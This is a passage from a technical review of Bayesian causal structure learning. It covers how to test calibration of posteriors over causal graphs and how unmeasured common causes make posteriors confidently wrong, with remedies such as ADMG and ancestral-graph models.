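| DiBS | 0.263 | 0.187 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 0.325 | 0.201 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
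| Gadget | 0.304 | 0.244 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Most precision figures are very low because a value produced by 1 graph in 1,000 counts as much as one produced by 900. When Emezue and colleagues dropped values with less than 5% probability, precision rose sharply for the methods that had scored lowest.

The target is a more basic problem, because with only 20 observations of 20 variables, a correct posterior should also cover many classes besides the true one, and this test penalises it for doing so. Gadget's large distance could reflect poor sampling or correct uncertainty about the class. The test would be fairer in small systems, where the effects could be compared with those from the exact posterior.

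For experimental design, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues propose letting each method choose interventions until the correct posterior has little entropy, then applying the usual measures. This makes expected SHD more trustworthy, but it mainly tests whether the method ends up near the true graph. Two methods could end at the same graph even if one was badly overconfident at the start. Counting the interventions each one needed would help tell them apart, though the count would also depend on the rule for choosing interventions.

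### Calibration

Arrow probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the arrows given probability 0.7 are real. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* checked this in 2026 on twelve simulated graphs with 25 variables. Only 1.8% of the arrows given a probability below 0.2 were real. Arrows given more than 0.8 had an average probability of 0.99, but only 93.6% were real. The paper calls this good calibration, but errors in that top group were about six times as common as the probabilities imply. Arrows given between 0.2 and 0.4 had an average probability of 0.28, and only 6.7% were real, though there were only a few dozen of them.

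Researchers often summarise such gaps in one number, the expected calibration error. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) defines it as the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. This measure can be misleading for sparse graphs. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) points out that in simulations where 3.2% of possible arrows were real, giving every arrow a probability of 0.032 would score well. The paper therefore puts more weight on the Brier score.

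These tests pool all arrows, so they don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a method finds 100 real edges and gives each direction a probability of ½. Half of those 200 arrows are real, so they look perfectly calibrated whatever the correct probabilities of the directions are. Now suppose the method also gives ½ to 200 other arrows, of which only 40 are real. Across all 400 arrows, 35% are real, so the miscalibration looks smaller than it is in the second group, where only 20% are. To test uncertainty about the equivalence class separately, one can check the calibration of the four CPDAG probabilities that an earlier section recommended reporting for each pair of variables.

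Simulation-based calibration is a stricter test, which *From Mice to Trains* (2026) describes for models of network data. One draws a truth from the prior, simulates data from that truth and computes the posterior. If the posterior is computed correctly, the truth should look like a random draw from it over many repetitions.

For causal graphs, one could count the arrows in the true graph and rank this count among those of the sampled graphs. Equivalent graphs have the same number of arrows, so this tests only uncertainty about the equivalence class. To test uncertainty about directions, one could keep only the sampled graphs in the true graph's class and rank the number of arrows that point from an earlier variable in the file to a later one. If each run returned copies of a single random member of the class, the true graph's count would fall above or below all the sampled counts too often.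 But a method that ignored the data and returned the prior would pass both tests, so one also needs a measure such as the log score.

*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) evaluates predictions of experts' answers about arrows with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to the true probabilities. It evaluates the graphs themselves only with expected SHD. None of the four measures in Zinage's comparison of methods distinguishes uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty due to non-identifiability. A separate count of the equivalent graphs SVI-DAG reaches does address non-identifiability, but it doesn't test whether those graphs get the right probabilities.

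### Checking the weights within a known class

The most direct test uses a class of graphs whose posterior probabilities are known. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with three Gaussian variables, T, X and Y, each with variance 1 and each pair with correlation ½. All six fully connected acyclic graphs over these variables can produce this distribution, and by symmetry each should get probability 1/6. Each method received up to 1,000 observations and had to infer what an individual's Y would have been if T had been −1. The correct answer is a distribution over three values. Y stays the same with probability ½, because it comes before T in half the graphs, and changes by one of two amounts in the others.

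With 1,000 observations, DECI, which learns a distribution over graphs, assigned 48.4% probability to T→X→Y and 45.0% to Y→T→X. Neither graph can produce the true distribution, and each typically makes a sample of this size about $10^{25}$ times less probable than a triangle does. Nearly all of DECI's probability was therefore in the wrong equivalence classes, even though its entropy of more than one bit might look like reasonable caution. Han and colleagues suggest that DECI's preference for sparse graphs contributed to the error.

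DiBS gave too much probability to the most likely outcomes and too little to the others. Its error in the mean was smaller than DECI's (0.14 compared with 0.24), but its error in the variance was larger (0.18 compared with 0.10). CAFE, a network trained on simulated systems to predict outcomes without producing a graph, had errors of 0.09 in the mean and 0.06 in the variance.

This test cannot detect the ordering bias described earlier, because each triangle fits exactly one ordering of the variables and CAFE's training simulator starts from random orderings. A second test could use the class of A→C→B, A←C→B and A←C←B. The correct weights for these graphs under BGe and a uniform prior are equal, but the same simulator would favour the fork, A←C→B.

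A complete check could run as follows:

1. Simulate data from a small system and compute the exact posterior with a score-equivalent prior.
2. Run the method and convert each sampled graph to its CPDAG.
3. Compare the probability of each class with its exact value. This tests finite-sample uncertainty.
4. Within each class, compare the members' shares with the exact shares. This tests identification uncertainty.
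5. Repeat with new data and new random starts, recording the errors of each run before averaging.

The last step avoids the weakness of the four-variable DiBS test, where averaging over runs could hide a collapse within each run. If a method claims to return independent draws, chance variation is easy to allow for. Thirty draws from six equally probable graphs should include each graph about five times, with a standard deviation of about two, so a run that returns thirty copies of one graph has clearly failed.

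When there are too many graphs to list, Tian and He's algorithm can still compute exact arrow probabilities for up to about 20 variables. For larger systems, one can plot the logarithm of the approximate posterior against $\log p(G)\,p(D \mid G)$. If the approximation is right, the points should fall on a line with slope 1, because the logarithm of the correct posterior differs from $\log p(G)\,p(D \mid G)$ by the same constant for every graph.

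*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* applies a version of this test that includes parameters to protein data. The slope was close to 1 with 100 measurements but not with all 4,200, where JSP-GFN underestimated the probabilities of the models it sampled. The plot contains only sampled models, so it can't show plausible graphs that the method never generates. If a method can report the probability of any given graph, one can check for missing graphs by using Wienöbst and colleagues' algorithm to draw other members of a sampled graph's Markov equivalence class. Under BGe and a uniform prior over DAGs, every graph in the class should get the same probability.

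## When the true system is not among the candidate graphs

The checks in the previous section compare an approximation with the exact posterior over DAGs. If an unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, no DAG over the measured variables is the true graph, so even the exact posterior is wrong. Neither kind of uncertainty includes this error, because both entropy terms are calculated as if the true graph were among the candidates.

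### How a posterior becomes sure of a wrong model

The posterior probabilities sum to 1 over the listed models, however badly all of them fit. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) describe an analyst who tosses a fair coin but considers only two equally wrong hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.4 or 0.6. Each toss changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.5, with heads favoring 0.6 and tails favoring 0.4, so a surplus of 12 heads or 12 tails gives one hypothesis a posterior probability above 99%. Chance surpluses tend to get larger with more tosses. One hypothesis gets more than 99% in 73% of data sets after 1,000 tosses, and in 99% of them after a million.

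If one hypothesis is closer to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, its posterior probability approaches 100% as data accumulate. But when the two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0.42 or 0.6, the worse one still gets a posterior probability above 99% in about 15% of data sets of 1,000 tosses. Yang and Zhu suspect that this explains why most branches in published evolutionary trees have a probability of 100%, so that biologists often report only the lower ones. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

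A wrong noise variance can have the same effect. Suppose measurements have mean 0 and variance 1, and an analyst compares "the mean is negative" with "the mean is positive". If the analyst assumes the right variance, one of the two hypotheses gets a posterior probability above 99% in 2% of large data sets. If the analyst assumes a variance of 1/9, this happens in 44% of them. The DiBS runs on protein data used a fixed noise variance that was wrong by about the same factor for any protein without parents.

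### A hidden cause of two variables

With the coin, the data at least contradict both hypotheses. A hidden common cause can be worse, because a wrong graph may fit perfectly. Let H be unmeasured, with variance ½, and let

$$A = H + \varepsilon_A, \qquad B = H + \varepsilon_B$$

with independent Gaussian noises of variance ½. A and B each have variance 1, and their correlation is ½. Changing A does nothing to B, and changing B does nothing to A. But the DAG A→B with slope ½ and noise variance ¾ produces exactly the same distribution of A and B, and so does B→A.

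In the earlier BGe example with 100 cases, a sample correlation of ½ makes an arrow in each direction about 140,000 times as probable as no arrow. Under a uniform prior, each direction gets a probability of almost exactly ½, and the graph without an arrow gets about 4 in a million. Yet the graph without an arrow is the only one of the three that predicts the effects of interventions correctly. The posterior entropy is 1 bit, and all of it appears to be uncertainty about direction.

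An experimenter who follows the previous advice would now set A and see no response in B, which rules out A→B. The observations and the experiment both fit B→A, so its probability goes to 1 and the entropy to 0. The expected information gain from setting B is then zero, so an experimenter following the design rule stops. If the experimenter had set B first, the same procedure would have ended with A→B. Both experiments are needed to show that the true system is not among the candidates, because neither variable responds to the other, yet they are correlated when left alone.

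### How strong the hidden cause has to be

*How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, a study from July 2026, works out when a false arrow appears in linear Gaussian systems with one hidden cause of two variables. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between A and B given B's measured parents. Adding A→B to the true graph changes the log marginal likelihood by about

$$\frac{N}{2}\log\frac{1}{1-\rho^2} - \frac12\log N$$

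where $N$ is the number of cases. The first term is the improvement in fit and the second is the penalty for another slope. They balance at the critical correlation

$$\rho_c = \sqrt{1 - N^{-1/N}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

| Cases | Critical correlation |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 |

(The formula omits terms that don't grow with $N$. In the BGe example, the exact balance at 100 cases is 0.23.)

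More data make the problem worse. A hidden cause too weak to matter in a small sample leads the posterior to give a false arrow high probability in a large one. A stricter penalty would not fix this, because it would also remove weak real effects.

The data also tend to favour one direction for the false arrow. Suppose H has variance 1 and affects A and B with slope 0.8, both noises have variance 1, and B also has a measured parent P, which has variance 1 and affects B with slope 2. The correlation between A and B is 0.39 given P and 0.21 without it. The larger correlation determines how much adding A→B improves the fit, because P is already among B's parents, while the smaller one determines the improvement from adding B→A. After 100 cases, this favours A→B by a factor of about 400. The false arrow tends to point to the variable whose measured parents explain more of its variance.

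In this example A→B←P is a collider, so the CPDAG shows A→B as a directed edge. The lower probability recommended earlier for reporting therefore also goes to 1. The bounds allow for any weighting of the graphs within a class, but not for graphs that are in none of the classes.

### Silent and noisy failures

A false edge can also change the probabilities of the true arrows around it. Take the chain W→X→Y→Z, with a hidden cause of W and Z. Without the hidden cause, the equivalence class has four members. With it, the posterior settles on graphs that also contain W→Z. This arrow forms a collider with Y→Z, which leaves only three members:

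| | Without the hidden cause | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W→X | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| X→Y | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Y→Z | 3/4 | 1 |
| W→Z (false) | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2 | 1.58 |

Every true arrow has become more probable and the entropy has fallen, so the posterior looks better than before. The study calls this a silent failure. In a "noisy" failure, the surrounding arrows have low probabilities. For example, if the true graph is A→C←B and A and B have a hidden common cause, the false edge between A and B completes a triangle. The equivalence class grows from one graph to six, and the probability of each true arrow drops from 1 to ½.

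To test this, the researchers computed exact BGe posteriors for systems of five variables with 5,000 observations. They used 20 combinations of graph and affected pair for each of four situations, with ten data sets for each combination. The arrows in the table show the change when they added the hidden cause:

| Around the affected pair | Entropy | Mean probability of true arrows | Probability of the false arrow |
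| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colliders, and the false arrow can keep or add to them (silent) | −3% | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.83 |
| Colliders, and the false arrow removes some (noisy) | +69% | 0.85 → 0.62 | 0.08 → 0.61 |
| No colliders, but the false arrow can create one (silent) | −19% | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.89 |
| No colliders before or after (noisy) | −2% | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.03 → 0.69 |

The last column gives the more probable direction of the false edge.

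The study seems too hopeful in claiming that noisy failures at least show the analyst not to trust the arrows. In the last row, the entropy and the true arrows look much as they did without a hidden cause, and an analyst sees only one of the two posteriors, so cannot compare them. Even in the triangle, a correct posterior over an equivalence class of six graphs would also give low arrow probabilities. Those probabilities suggest running an experiment to find the directions, but they give no reason to doubt the edge between A and B, which looks certain.

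### Adding hidden causes to the candidates

The main remedy is to put hidden common causes on the list. An acyclic directed mixed graph (ADMG) has ordinary arrows and also two-headed edges, where A↔B means that A and B share an unmeasured cause. Ashman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning in the Presence of Latent Confounders via Neural ADMG Learning*, approximate a posterior over such graphs. Their method, N-ADMG, takes observational data and works as follows:

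1. Draw a graph from a learned distribution, which treats the arrows and the two-headed edges as independent of one another.
2. For each two-headed edge, add an unmeasured variable that affects both ends. A neural network estimates its value in each case from the measured variables.
3. Predict each variable with neural networks, adding a contribution from its measured parents to one from its hidden parents.
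4. Adjust the networks and the edge probabilities to maximise the ELBO.

The prior over graphs penalises

$$h(G_D, G_B) = \mathrm{tr}\bigl(e^{G_D}\bigr) - d + \sum_{ij} (G_D)_{ij}\,(G_B)_{ij}$$

where $G_D$ holds the arrows, $G_B$ the two-headed edges and $d$ is the number of variables. The first two terms penalise cycles, as in DiBS. The last one counts the pairs that have both an arrow and a hidden common cause.

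Ashman and colleagues prove that with infinite data, all the probability goes to the true ADMG if the mechanisms are nonlinear with additive noise and each hidden variable affects just one pair of observed variables, with no arrow between them. The last condition is a serious restriction. If sicker patients are more likely to get a drug that works, unmeasured severity affects both treatment and recovery, and treatment also affects recovery, so the true graph is again not among the candidates.

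They tested the method on a simulated system of five variables with two hidden causes. DECI is the natural comparison because it considers only DAGs. F-scores range from 0 to 1. The last column shows the error in estimated causal effects.

| Method | F-score, arrows | F-score, hidden causes | Error in effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-ADMG | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.022 |
| N-ADMG without the last penalty term | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.239 |
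| DECI | 0.50 | 0 | 0.046 |

N-ADMG found nearly all the hidden causes, but its advantage over DECI in estimating effects was no larger than DECI's standard error of 0.025. Without the last penalty term, N-ADMG added a false arrow between two variables that share a hidden cause, and its error rose tenfold. Much of its success therefore depends on the assumption that the drug example violates.

Because N-ADMG draws edges independently, it also can't express the conclusion that either A→B or A↔B is present, but not both.

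### The price in identification uncertainty

Without such restrictions on the mechanisms, allowing hidden causes makes the equivalence classes larger. In the example with A and B, the graphs that fit are now A→B, B→A and A↔B. If they are equally probable, the entropy is 1.58 bits instead of 1, and the true explanation has probability 1/3 instead of 0. If an arrow and a hidden cause may also occur together, five graphs fit, and equal probabilities give an entropy of 2.32 bits. More observations of A and B would not reduce this entropy.

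In larger systems, even the adjacencies can be uncertain. Jahn and colleagues give the example X→Y→Z with a hidden common cause of Y and Z. Adding an arrow X→Z changes none of the independencies. X and Z are already dependent through Y, and given Y, they are dependent through the hidden cause, because Y is a collider on that path. A random ADMG has many triples like this, and most of their optional arrows can be added or removed independently of one another, which is why the average equivalence class is so much larger for ADMGs than for DAGs.

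Ancestral graphs are a more compact alternative, with at most one edge between each pair of variables. An arrow from A to B means that A causes B, perhaps indirectly, and a two-headed edge means that neither causes the other. Jahn and colleagues note that maximal ancestral graphs, one type of ancestral graph, may have smaller equivalence classes, since all members of a class have the same adjacencies. But one such graph can represent an enormous number of ADMGs, so knowing the graph can still leave uncertainty about which ADMG is correct.

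Bazaluk, de Souza da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs*, estimate that six variables have about 130 million possible ancestral graphs, compared with 3.8 million DAGs. They train a GFlowNet to sample ancestral graphs in proportion to a score. Because equivalent graphs fit the data equally well, they then ask an expert about the pair of variables for which an answer should reduce the entropy most. They allow for the answer being wrong and use it to update the graphs' probabilities with Bayes' rule.

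Some conclusions still hold with the larger list. In the mouse family, the father's weight is independent of the grand-offspring's once we know the offspring's. If a hidden variable affected both the offspring and the grand-offspring, knowing the offspring's weight would open a path through that variable and make the father's and grand-offspring's weights dependent. Under faithfulness, the independence therefore rules out such a variable, and the arrow from offspring to grand-offspring stays. The arrows from the parents are less certain. The data still show that the offspring's weight doesn't affect the parents' weights, but a hidden cause could explain the association between one parent's weight and the offspring's.

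### Feedback and non-Gaussian noise

*Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang and colleagues, 2025) allows feedback as well as hidden causes. Its method, BayCausal, samples linear models in which each variable's own noise is non-Gaussian but the hidden causes are Gaussian. An arrow passes on the non-Gaussian noise of its cause, while a hidden cause adds only a shared Gaussian part, so the two produce different patterns in the data. The method assumes that no two feedback loops share a variable.

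In simulations of an acyclic system with five variables and two hidden causes, Jin and colleagues kept the arrows with posterior probability above ½. This gave exactly the right graph in 27 of 50 data sets with 1,000 observations and in all 50 with 5,000. LiNG-D, a non-Bayesian method that allows feedback but no hidden causes, never found the right graph. With 1,000 observations, 49% of its arrows were false, and with 5,000, 43% still were. Its most common result replaced one hidden cause with a direct arrow and the other with a feedback loop. Analysts who leave hidden causes out of the candidate graphs may therefore find feedback that isn't there.

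BayCausal also did well when the simulated hidden causes weren't Gaussian. It scored 0.92 on this system and 0.99 on one with feedback (1 is perfect agreement with the true arrows). Other wrong noise models cause larger errors. Chikahara found that two Bayesian methods assuming constant noise variance recovered graphs poorly when the variance depended on other variables, although the tests measured accuracy, not overconfidence.

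### What can reveal a failure

Agreement between restarts and good calibration on simulated DAGs can't reveal a missing hidden cause, because neither tests whether the list of candidates includes the true graph. If it doesn't, even a perfect sampler would return the same wrong posterior on every restart.

Comparing the data with the predictions of the most probable graphs can reveal some failures. It would expose a noise variance that is far too small, and the coin, whose share of heads is close to neither 0.4 nor 0.6. But it can't expose the hidden cause of A and B, or the one behind the false arrow W→Z. In both cases a DAG matches the Gaussian distribution exactly, so no amount of observational data would reveal the failure.

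Other hidden causes can be detected from the data, even with Gaussian noise. Suppose A affects B, D affects C, and B and C share a hidden cause. Then B and C are dependent, but A is independent of C, and D is independent of B. No DAG over these four variables alone implies this pattern. If the edge between B and C points to C, A affects C through B, so the DAG needs another arrow A→C that exactly cancels this effect. If it points to B, the same problem arises with D. An analyst can look for such cases by checking whether variables that the best graphs connect are independent in the data. Exact cancellation is possible, but a hidden cause is usually more plausible.

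Non-Gaussian noise makes more failures detectable. If H in the first example is not Gaussian, fitting either A→B or B→A leaves noise that depends on the supposed cause, so a test of independence will reject both given enough data.

The analyst has to rely on experiments or outside knowledge when the data show no sign of a failure. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* recommends using even incomplete knowledge of which pairs of variables might share a hidden cause. A biologist who suspects that cell age affects two proteins could allow a two-headed edge between those two only and recompute the posterior. This adds far fewer graphs than allowing hidden causes between every pair, and it shows which conclusions depend on leaving cell age out.
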